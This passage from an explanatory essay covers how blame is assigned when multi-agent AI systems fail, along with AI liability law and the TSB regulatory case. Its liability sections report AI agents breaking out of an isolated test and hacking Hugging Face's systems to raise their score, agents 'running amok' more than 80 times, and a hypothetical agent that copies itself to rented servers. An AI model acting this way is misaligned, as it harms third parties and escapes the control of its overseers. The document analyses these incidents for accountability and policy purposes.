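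In simulations of "adaptive accountability", software traces responsibility among agents as they run, with a reported attribution accuracy of 0.97. This is easier than tracing a real failure because the researchers already know which agents are at fault and can check every answer. In a real failure, nobody has that knowledge in advance, and several agents may have erred. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) also tests its method on an easier case, using only runs with a single error. It leaves out runs by a single agent because existing methods already get nearly all of them right, which suggests that most of the difficulty comes from having several agents.

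### How far experts agree

A score of 45 per cent means that the program agreed with the official answer 45 per cent of the time. The experts who wrote the answers for Who&When were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between experts before any discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts scored 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. This agreement is respectable, but two competent people would still blame different agents in many cases.

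*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Three experienced AI engineers independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked only 16.2 per cent, and just one marked 56.1 per cent. Some of the difference from Chen and colleagues' figures comes from the task, because people who may mark any number of steps have more ways to disagree than people who must choose one. But some of it comes from real disagreement about how the agents should have done the job. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will consider it a mistake to begin by writing code, while another may not.

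In and colleagues argue that language models only looked bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they let models give several ranked answers, the rankings matched the experts' fairly well. Their argument goes a little too far, since a model can get a good ranking score without being able to identify the single decisive step. Their main point is sound, though, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that a newer version of Who&When accepts more than one answer for some failures.

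A developer can handle this disagreement by checking every step that an expert or a model flagged. The disagreement is a bigger problem if a company wants to name a culprit, because the company can choose whichever of the three defensible answers suits it.

### Two rules, two culprits

Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame when one makes a mistake and another fails to catch it. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. Under the second approach, if a later agent had the explicit job of checking for such mistakes, its missed check is the decisive step, because the run could still have recovered until then.

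In the refund example, the look-up agent reported no earlier refund, and the reviewing agent passed the claim because it read the same outdated records. The retailer's look-up agent is at fault under the earliest-error rule, while the reviewing agent, which an outside supplier built, is at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule. Both verdicts come from the same log and neither involves a factual mistake, but a retailer in a dispute with its supplier would much prefer the second rule.

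Their rule has a good rationale. A system with a checking agent is supposed to tolerate some mistakes, and fixing the check may be the most useful repair. But a checker can fail because somebody gave it poor information, as the retailer did when it kept the supplier out of the ledger.

Chen and colleagues also showed how much the program's accuracy depends on the log. In their tests, the program was given the correct answer to each task. It found the right step in about 30 per cent of failures when it could see what each agent had been told and how the system was set up, and in about 17 per cent when it could not. Letting it rerun parts of the job to test its hypotheses raised the score only to 33 per cent. All these figures assume an accurate log, which investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not take for granted.

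### Dividing responsibility into shares

If several parties contributed, giving each a share of responsibility may make more sense than picking one. The best-known formula comes from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that party decisive. The score is 1 for a party that could have prevented the outcome alone (k = 0), and 0 for a party that no such changes would make decisive.

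Suppose five reviewing agents vote on a software change that needs three approvals, and the change passes but turns out to be harmful. If the vote was 3 to 2, each approver was decisive and scores 1, because switching any one approval would have blocked the change. If the vote was 5 to 0, the change would still have passed 4 to 1 had one approver switched. Two others would have had to reject it before that approver's vote became decisive, so k = 2 and each approver scores 1/3.

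When more parties approve, each approver's score therefore falls, although the harm is the same and none of them behaved any better. The scores also don't have to add up to 1. An alternative, the Shapley value, divides a fixed total among the parties. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the outcome when it joins the group, taken over every possible order of joining.

| Vote | Chockler and Halpern: each approver | Total | Shapley value: each approver | Total |
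|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 to 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/5 | 1 |

The share decreases under both formulas. A low score is a reasonable measure of how much one vote mattered, but it would be a poor excuse. Thompson's objection to "somebody else would have done it" also applies here, since each of the five approvers could point to the other four.

The score also depends on the approval rule, which the reviewers did not choose. If the company had required all five to approve, each approver in the 5 to 0 vote could have blocked the change alone and would score 1. When nobody could have prevented a harm alone, logicians ask who could have prevented the situation in which nobody was responsible, a related idea they call higher-order responsibility. Here, that could be the manager who set the requirement at three approvals. The manager may have had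 a good reason, because a unanimity rule lets one faulty reviewer block every change.

Counting five separate votes can mislead if the five agents are copies of one model reading the same outdated wiki, because updating the wiki might have changed all five votes at once. In that case, whoever maintains the wiki would have been decisive and would score 1, but only if the person doing the calculation included the maintainer.

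*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to take account of what each party was able to do. In its example, two driverless cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance. The chance of a crash would therefore have been 20 per cent if only the first had braked, 60 per cent if only the second had, and 12 per cent if both had.

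Each car's share is the increase in crash risk from its not braking, averaged over the cases where the other car brakes and where it doesn't. For the first car, that is half of (0.6 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.2), or 0.64. For the second, it is half of (0.2 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.6), or 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both had braked, so it counts toward neither car's share. Neither car braked, but the first gets a larger share because it had more control over the outcome.

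This captures control better than a simple count of votes does, but it leaves out knowledge. A driver who did not know the road was icy would get the same share as one who had just seen the warning sign. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern also kept blame separate from responsibility, calculating it by averaging a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before it acted.

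### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April, claim that no acceptable set of shares exists for some combinations of people and AI agents. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals:

1. A party gets a share only if its action affected the outcome.
2. A party's share can't exceed the probability it could have given to that outcome, knowing what it knew and what it was about to do.
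3. At least one party's share reaches some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem covers systems with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, such as a doctor who corrects the recommendations of an AI that adapts to the corrections. It assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would have approved and what the agent works out for itself. It also assumes that the loop settles into a steady state, and that people can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they can affect it.

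Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes is hidden from the supervisor. Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. They argue that there are some outcomes nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. Condition 2 then limits each member's share to at most 1 − Λ, so if the smallest loop has n members, their shares total at most n(1 − Λ). Condition 1 prevents anyone outside the loop from taking the rest, so the shares can't add up to 1 if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

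For a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, for a total of 0.9, so a tenth is left unassigned. The proof doesn't use condition 3. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that more auditing or transparency can't help unless it also reduces the agents' autonomy.

As first described, none of their three worked examples crosses the threshold. Λ is 0.175 for the hospital and 0.621 for the trading firm, and the theorem doesn't apply to the government office because it has no feedback loop. The trading firm crosses the threshold only after they increase its agents' autonomy. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency.

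The proof has weak points too. It assumes that if an agent's reasoning is hard to predict, its results must be too. It may be impossible to predict which refunds an erratic agent will get wrong, but if it gets one in five wrong, some wrong refunds are almost certain over a day. The proof also assumes that outsiders can't affect the loop because their actions don't change the rules its members follow. But a manager can change what the loop produces by shortening a deadline, without changing any of those rules.

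The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Adding people would therefore make it easier to assign all the responsibility, which is the reverse of the problem of many hands.

### Assigning responsibility by role

Condition 2 is the hardest to accept as a description of how institutions work. Suppose a driver reaches for his phone, which carries a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody, and somebody dies. Under condition 2, he could bear at most one ten-thousandth of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the rest unless others could have made the crash much more likely. Conditions 2 and 4 therefore conflict for almost any rare accident, with or without AI. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned shares that added up to 100 per cent, but it didn't cap the driver's 67 per cent at the probability of a crash. Thompson's standard for executives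 sets no such cap either.

Tibebu and Shemtaga overstate when they say that every accountability framework in history has assumed that some identifiable party had enough causal involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility. In Bovens's sense of accountability, the retailer's board can demand an explanation from the head of customer service because of the job she holds, without first calculating her share of the loss. It can demand an equally full explanation from the operations manager, and the two obligations don't have to add up to 1.

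Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an organisation with highly autonomous agents can still assign all the responsibility if it gives up conditions 1 and 2, for example by naming one overseer. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if condition 1 requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. So even if the proof can be repaired, the theorem does not rule out accountability by role.

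It does contain a fair warning, because the overseer in the example has no influence on the outcome. A company that appoints such a person has somebody to blame after a failure but no better control of its agents. The head of customer service, by contrast, chose the deadline and could have suspended the system.

### What a correct attribution can support

Failure attribution is well suited to repair because it defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the task succeed. An engineer can make the correction, run the failed jobs again and see whether they succeed. A program that finds the right step less than half the time can still be useful, since checking a wrong lead may take the engineer only a few minutes.

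Even a perfectly accurate program would be a bad way to judge people. Suppose the refund log also records the employee's clicks. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the decisive step for each of the 90 payments could well be her approval, because checking was explicitly her job and she had the last chance to stop the money. A rejection would have prevented the loss, and the retailer could present this as an objective finding that she caused it. That would make her a moral crumple zone even though the analysis contained no error.

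Whether she was to blame depends on her working conditions, which the log barely covers. It might show the short gaps between her clicks, but not that her manager had set the workload. Before any of these runs began, the platform engineer had refused to open the ledger. That refusal is not a step in any of the runs' logs, so a program that has to pick a step could never pick it.

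## Liability when a defendant says the AI acted on its own

A court can look beyond the log and hear evidence about who set a workload or refused access to a ledger. But an injured person first needs someone to sue, and a company may argue that it isn't liable because its AI acted on its own, which is known as the autonomy defence.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried something close to this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could pay the full fare and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but according to another page, he had to apply before flying. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88, essentially the difference between the fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate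 a BC man*.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). News reports wrongly attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The argument would have been odd even about a human, since employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers.

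The Air Canada chatbot case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, rather than holding it automatically liable. Sookman regrets that the tribunal said so little about why it found a lack of care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, and might have done better if it had shown how it tested the answers. The chatbot was also reportedly not built with AI.

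Courts had reached similar results long before. In 1972 a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That reasoning is a rather poor fit for an agent that chooses its own methods, so a defendant might hope for a different result.

### What California's AB 316 removes

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" a plaintiff alleges. Legislators passed the rule, Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now California Civil Code section 1714.46, before any defendant had won with that argument. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, it covers the whole supply chain, including a business that bought an AI product and can't see how it works.

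Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives an example in which a company skips safety tests on its navigation software to save money. A car using the software speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The company can't avoid liability by saying the software decided to accelerate, but it can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

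The statute does not create strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, although the industry group TechNet objected that the bill would. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection, that courts might exclude any evidence about what the AI did. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to specify the remaining defences, which answers most of that objection.

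The law bars a developer from arguing that its agent chose to do something by itself, but not from arguing that no careful developer would have expected an agent to do it. The two arguments are hard to separate because they may rest on the same facts. The second is at least more useful to a court, because the developer has to explain what it tested and what it found. If the retailer in the refund example sued its supplier in California, the supplier could not blame the duplicate payments on the reviewing agent's independence, but it could still point out that the retailer had refused it access to the ledger.

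No court appears to have ruled on section 1714.46 by late November 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with the autonomy defence, and cites Air Canada as its example of a defendant who tried it. The law does not affect other arguments available to AI companies. According to the National Law Review, they may claim that a chatbot's output is protected speech, or rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from claims over other people's content.

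So AB 316 may change few verdicts. Its supporters' best argument is that it saves time. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of its sponsors, said courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

### The state's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes his two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

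CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had written in August that agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Under AB 316, that would not be a defence if Hugging Face sued, though it may be a fair description of the breach. AB 316 less clearly covers Bonta's suit, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and he is suing on behalf of the public.

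The main dispute will probably be about foreseeability. Bonta says the breach "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Foreseeability in negligence cases generally concerns the kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events, much like Thompson's standard for executives. OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before tests restarted on 7 July.

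The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Any that happened after July are also weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen before the breach.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

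Two lawsuits by non-profits also cite the agents' autonomy against the companies. According to Atkins's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026), the one filed on 29 September alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, also targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. It describes AI models that "acted without human intervention". AB 316 only limits defences, so it doesn't stop plaintiffs from saying this.

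Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, but it could count far more violations or fewer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could prevent that.

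The suit names no executive, although the state has left room to add defendants. Florida, by contrast, sued Altman personally in June over the safety of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### If the agents had been employees

If 700 OpenAI employees had hacked Hugging Face to get a better score on an internal test, OpenAI would be liable for the damage. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't apply when the hacker is an AI, because an AI has no legal duties to break and so commits no wrong for the company to answer for. Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI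 were negligent.

| Basis of liability | What Hugging Face would have to prove | A likely reply from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee did wrong in the course of the job | The agents were not employees |
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | It had isolated the test and repaired the weaknesses it knew about |
| Strict liability | OpenAI's activity was unusually dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | The activity doesn't belong in this category, or Hugging Face's own security was partly at fault |

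Treating agents as employees would close this gap but open another. Employers generally aren't liable when an employee abandons the job to pursue a private quarrel. Weil thinks the same reasoning would probably excuse a company whose model pursued an unintended goal it had picked up in training. Companies would then have an incentive to show that their agents had pursued such goals. He thinks OpenAI would have been liable under this approach, because its agents were pursuing a high score, which was the aim OpenAI had set.

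When Weil wrote in July, the most obvious complaint against OpenAI was that it had switched off safeguards for the test. He doubted that this was negligent, given what OpenAI knew and the value of the test. The reports of 26 August made the negligence case much stronger, because a claimant could now ask why tests restarted after agents had taken over the software store.

### Strict liability and its critics

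Weil would rather make the developer pay without proof of negligence. The law already holds people liable this way for activities that remain dangerous even with reasonable care, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. He puts frontier AI development in the same category. His evidence is that OpenAI had rules against hacking, had trained its models to follow them and had isolated the test, yet the agents still got out.

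That evidence looks weaker than it did in July. An accident that follows several mishandled warnings doesn't show that reasonable care would have failed to prevent it. The breaches in Irregular's tests don't show this either, since a simple check might have prevented them.

Weil is more convincing when he argues that fault is too hard to prove. Nobody has settled what careful training of an AI model involves, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Outsiders know about the advice of 27 June only because OpenAI published it, and a more secretive company might have left Hugging Face with nothing to show a court. Judges could reduce this problem by ordering disclosure, but the victim would still need experts to explain what the developer should have done.

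He also argues that strict liability leads developers to look for the cheapest way to cut risk. Suppose a $10,000 check would reduce the chance of a $2 million accident from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The check prevents $30,000 in losses on average, so a company that always pays for its accidents will probably do it. A company that pays only if someone proves negligence may skip the check if it doubts that a court would find out.

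The cost could also discourage useful tests. Governments and other companies benefit from knowing how well a model can hack, but the developer alone would pay when a test went wrong. It might test less and release models it understood less well. Weil can answer that strict liability would also cover harm after release, so a developer that tested too little could pay more later. That incentive works only if victims can trace the harm to the model.

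A company also can't pay more than it has. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, starting while they are still using a model internally. Insurers could insist on checks before covering a test. But insurance works best when accidents are unrelated, and thousands of copies of one model might fail in the same way on the same day. Small developers might not find affordable cover.

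Weil accepts that some risks are uninsurable. For these he suggests punitive damages in proportion to the risk the company took, even if the actual harm was small. A jury would have to put a dollar value on the risk of a disaster that never happened. A one in 100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss is an expected loss of $10 million. If experts' estimates of the chance ranged from one in a million to one in 10,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual damages will be constitutional, so a small loss could support only a limited award.

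Victims and suppliers may share the fault, as they did in some of the other 2026 breaches. If developers paid for everything, the owner of a badly secured server would have less reason to fix it. Under strict liability, a court can still reduce a careless victim's award, and a developer can still seek a contribution from a careless contractor.

Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that would hold AI developers liable even if they took care. As Weil describes the bills, the developer pays if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent. This would protect victims when nobody else is at fault, but it would also give developers a reason to look for a careless user, such as an employee who clicked "approve".

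### Why a company might still blame its staff

Blaming an employee usually does little to help a company defend a claim by an injured outsider. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work, so a company that points to its engineer's carelessness helps the claimant prove negligence. If a customer had sued Amazon over the December outage, "user error" would have been a poor defense because the user was an Amazon employee.

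Inside a company, individuals can benefit a lot from avoiding blame. Suppose a court orders the company to pay $5 million after a failed test. Shareholders lose the same amount whether the fault lay with the engineer on call or the executive who refused to pay for monitoring. But an internal inquiry may determine whether the engineer or the executive loses a bonus or a job. If the executive chooses who runs the inquiry, the engineer is in a weak position to contest the blame, and the monitoring budget may not change.

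In California, a corporation owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was sufficiently involved, for example by authorising it. A company facing such a claim therefore has a financial reason to show that someone junior made the decision.

Liability also gives companies reasons both to keep records and to avoid them. Mondaq advises companies to document testing, monitoring and human oversight, because these records can show reasonable care now that the autonomy defence is gone. The same records can also show that somebody saw a warning and carried on, and managers who expect a lawsuit may prefer that nobody writes an honest account of why.

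### The European rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

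The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

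The directive does not cover most of the failures companies have had with agents. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to personal property or data, and not for purely financial loss. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under the directive, and OpenAI's internal research model was never on the market.

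Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Victims generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so in a country that misses the deadline they would have to use the existing national rules. Judges would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they could.

### Agents with no known owner

Lopez (2026) observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill announced on 1 October, would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. But it may be impossible to tell which company or person is behind an agent. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent that controls its own cryptocurrency wallet and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez knows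 of no documented case but thinks current technology would allow one.

A more common problem is likely to be that the victim can't identify the agent's owner. Hugging Face was in this position for five days in July. Even Lucy would have had somebody who set it up and somebody who developed its model. AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that Lucy acted on its own. The developer might still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what a stranger would do with a model that anyone can download.

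The Rhode Island and New York approach also has a problem when the user is anonymous. If the developer pays only when no user was at fault, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Victims will usually lose if they have to prove that an unknown person was careful.

Criminal cases are harder still, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that hire people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. The workers may not know what they are helping with, and the user's intentions may be unknown. Krook would hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Extending strict liability to the workers seems unwise, because a courier may be the only person the police can find and could become a moral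 crumple zone, taking the blame for everyone who gave the orders.

### Making the agent a legal person

Another answer is to let victims sue the agent. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. The idea has some precedent, since companies are legal persons and have no minds either. An agent with its own money or insurance could compensate a victim who never found out who launched it.

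The main objection is that this could shield the agent's makers. A company could give an agent $10,000, assign it risky work and keep the profits. If the agent caused $5 million of damage and was the only party liable, the victim would recover at most $10,000. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy warning against letting those who profit from AI escape liability in this way. Companies can already use poorly funded subsidiaries for a similar purpose, but a subsidiary has directors whom a court can question.

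Lawmakers could make the agent a legal person and keep its maker liable too. The maker then couldn't use the agent's personhood to avoid liability, but most of the reason for personhood would disappear whenever the maker is known and can pay. Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose an alternative to personhood, summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. Under their proposal, courts could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind it. Courts would consider, among other things, how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal.

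This might help with laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. The factors are not yet a recognised legal test, and a court would still have to choose among the developer, the deployer and the user.

For an agent with no owner, personhood would help victims only if the agent had assets that a court could reach. If Lucy ignored an order to pay or to stop, the court would have to order the company renting out the server to shut it down, and the court can do that without making Lucy a person.

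## Naming a responsible manager in advance, and the TSB case

Making an AI agent a legal person would give victims somebody to sue after a failure. British banks, by contrast, must record in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, so a regulator knows whom to question if that part fails. In 2023 this led to a fine for Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, over a computer migration that went badly wrong in 2018.

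### Statements, maps and reasonable steps

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are safe and sound.

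Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for. The bank also keeps a management responsibilities map, which shows how these fit together across the firm. According to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), banks certify every year that staff below the senior managers in roles that could cause harm are fit and proper, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

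Under the duty of responsibility, if the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that activity, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had first legislated for a presumption of guilt that managers would have had to rebut, but replaced it in 2016. Reversing the burden of proof would have suited cases in which the firm holds most of the evidence, but it would also have required managers to reconstruct, perhaps years later, everything they had done to prevent a problem.

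A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The PRA used this rule against Abarca. It considered whether his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position, not whether he had made the best possible decision.

### A bank, its supplier and 85 more suppliers

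TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in March 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB onto a version of its own platform. It aimed to complete the move by the end of 2017. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build and run the new platform.

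SABIS in turn relied on 85 other companies, 11 of which supplied critical or important services. TSB had no direct contracts with these companies for this work, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca calls them TSB's "fourth parties". If one of them was not ready, TSB would probably hear about it only through SABIS.

TSB moved most of its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. By then, going back to the Lloyds systems was practically impossible. Some digital services improved a lot within three days, but TSB did not resolve everything until 10 December. The PRA put the number of affected customers at 1.9 million. According to Technology's Legal Edge, TSB paid them about £32.7 million in redress, an average of roughly £17 each.

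In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The Bank of England said the total of £48.65 million would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not settled. The PRA found that TSB had relied too heavily on SABIS because the two companies belonged to the same group.

### What Abarca failed to do

Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration programme, and he chaired the committee that oversaw its delivery. TSB's documents also listed him as responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, and its risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable. Before he joined TSB in October 2015, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

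The PRA's case rests on a fairly short series of events.

| Date | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Abarca and other executives reported defects and slow recovery in services that had already moved | A formal reassessment of whether SABIS could deliver the rest |
| October 2017 | A risk report told the board that TSB still could not understand the risks in SABIS's service, including those from its suppliers | A complete system for managing those suppliers, which SABIS was still developing in February |
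| 5 April 2018 | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable it would be ready by 19 April, though some tests were unfinished | An updated letter once the tests were done |
| 4–10 April | Four critical suppliers told SABIS they were ready, mostly with caveats | A check on whether SABIS had examined these claims critically |
| 17 April | Abarca attested to SABIS's readiness in one paragraph | The SABIS letter itself, which was not in the board's papers |

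In that paragraph Abarca wrote of SABIS's assurance, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The PRA concluded that the assurance was partly a statement of "good intention or expectations", and that he had relied on it without investigating or challenging it enough. It listed three failings. He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems. He did not get enough assurance about what SABIS and its critical suppliers had finished, or about how SABIS was managing those suppliers. He also did not consider the risks of the arrangement as a whole. The suppliers' contracts followed the PRA's rules, but this was no defence.

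None of this required him to predict which server would fail. SABIS completed the outstanding tests on 17 April, and he could then have asked for a new letter and attached it to the board's papers. That alone might not have prevented the breakdown, because SABIS could have sent another confident letter. A proper reassessment in the autumn would have had a better chance of preventing it.

The PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15 per cent of his £777,356.86 income in the tax year before the migration. He settled early and got a 30 per cent discount, so he paid £81,620, about a tenth of that year's income.

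### Accountability or a scapegoat

On the published facts, Abarca had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. He had helped write the report on the earlier defects, and he knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS gave its assurance. He had been "instrumental" in postponing the first migration date in 2017, so he could have argued for another delay with some hope of success. Unlike the retailer's employee with 72 seconds for each refund, he had months to ask questions and a staff to help him.

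The case also closely fits Bovens's idea of accountability. Abarca had a defined role before anything went wrong, a regulator questioned how he had performed it, and he faced a consequence. The PRA stated that it did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. Its published reasons are specific enough for another chief information officer to learn from, unlike "user error" or OpenAI's statement that its tests "resumed".

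The argument that Abarca was a scapegoat rests on how many other people took part. The board had a 972-page memorandum, and any director could have asked to see the SABIS letter. Another senior manager shared responsibility for outsourcing. Every member of the executive committee had to attest that their own function was ready. In January 2018 TSB's risk team had warned that an April migration would depart from three of the principles meant to keep the project safe. External consultants had written more than 40 reports. Yet Abarca appears to be the only individual the regulators fined, and the PRA did not explain in its notice why it stopped with him.

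There may be a good reason why only Abarca was penalised. His attestation was the only one with a paragraph on SABIS's readiness, and the board relied on it. The other executives may have taken reasonable steps in their own areas. But the public can't check this, because the regulators publish detailed accounts only of people they penalise. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the case against him either.

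He wasn't a scapegoat who took the blame in the bank's place. TSB paid almost 600 times as much as he did, though that money came from the bank and not from its directors. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, also left after the failure (East & Partners, *TSB Fined £48.65m After IT Meltdown*, 2022). Leaving was a consequence for him, but it doesn't show what he did wrong, if anything.

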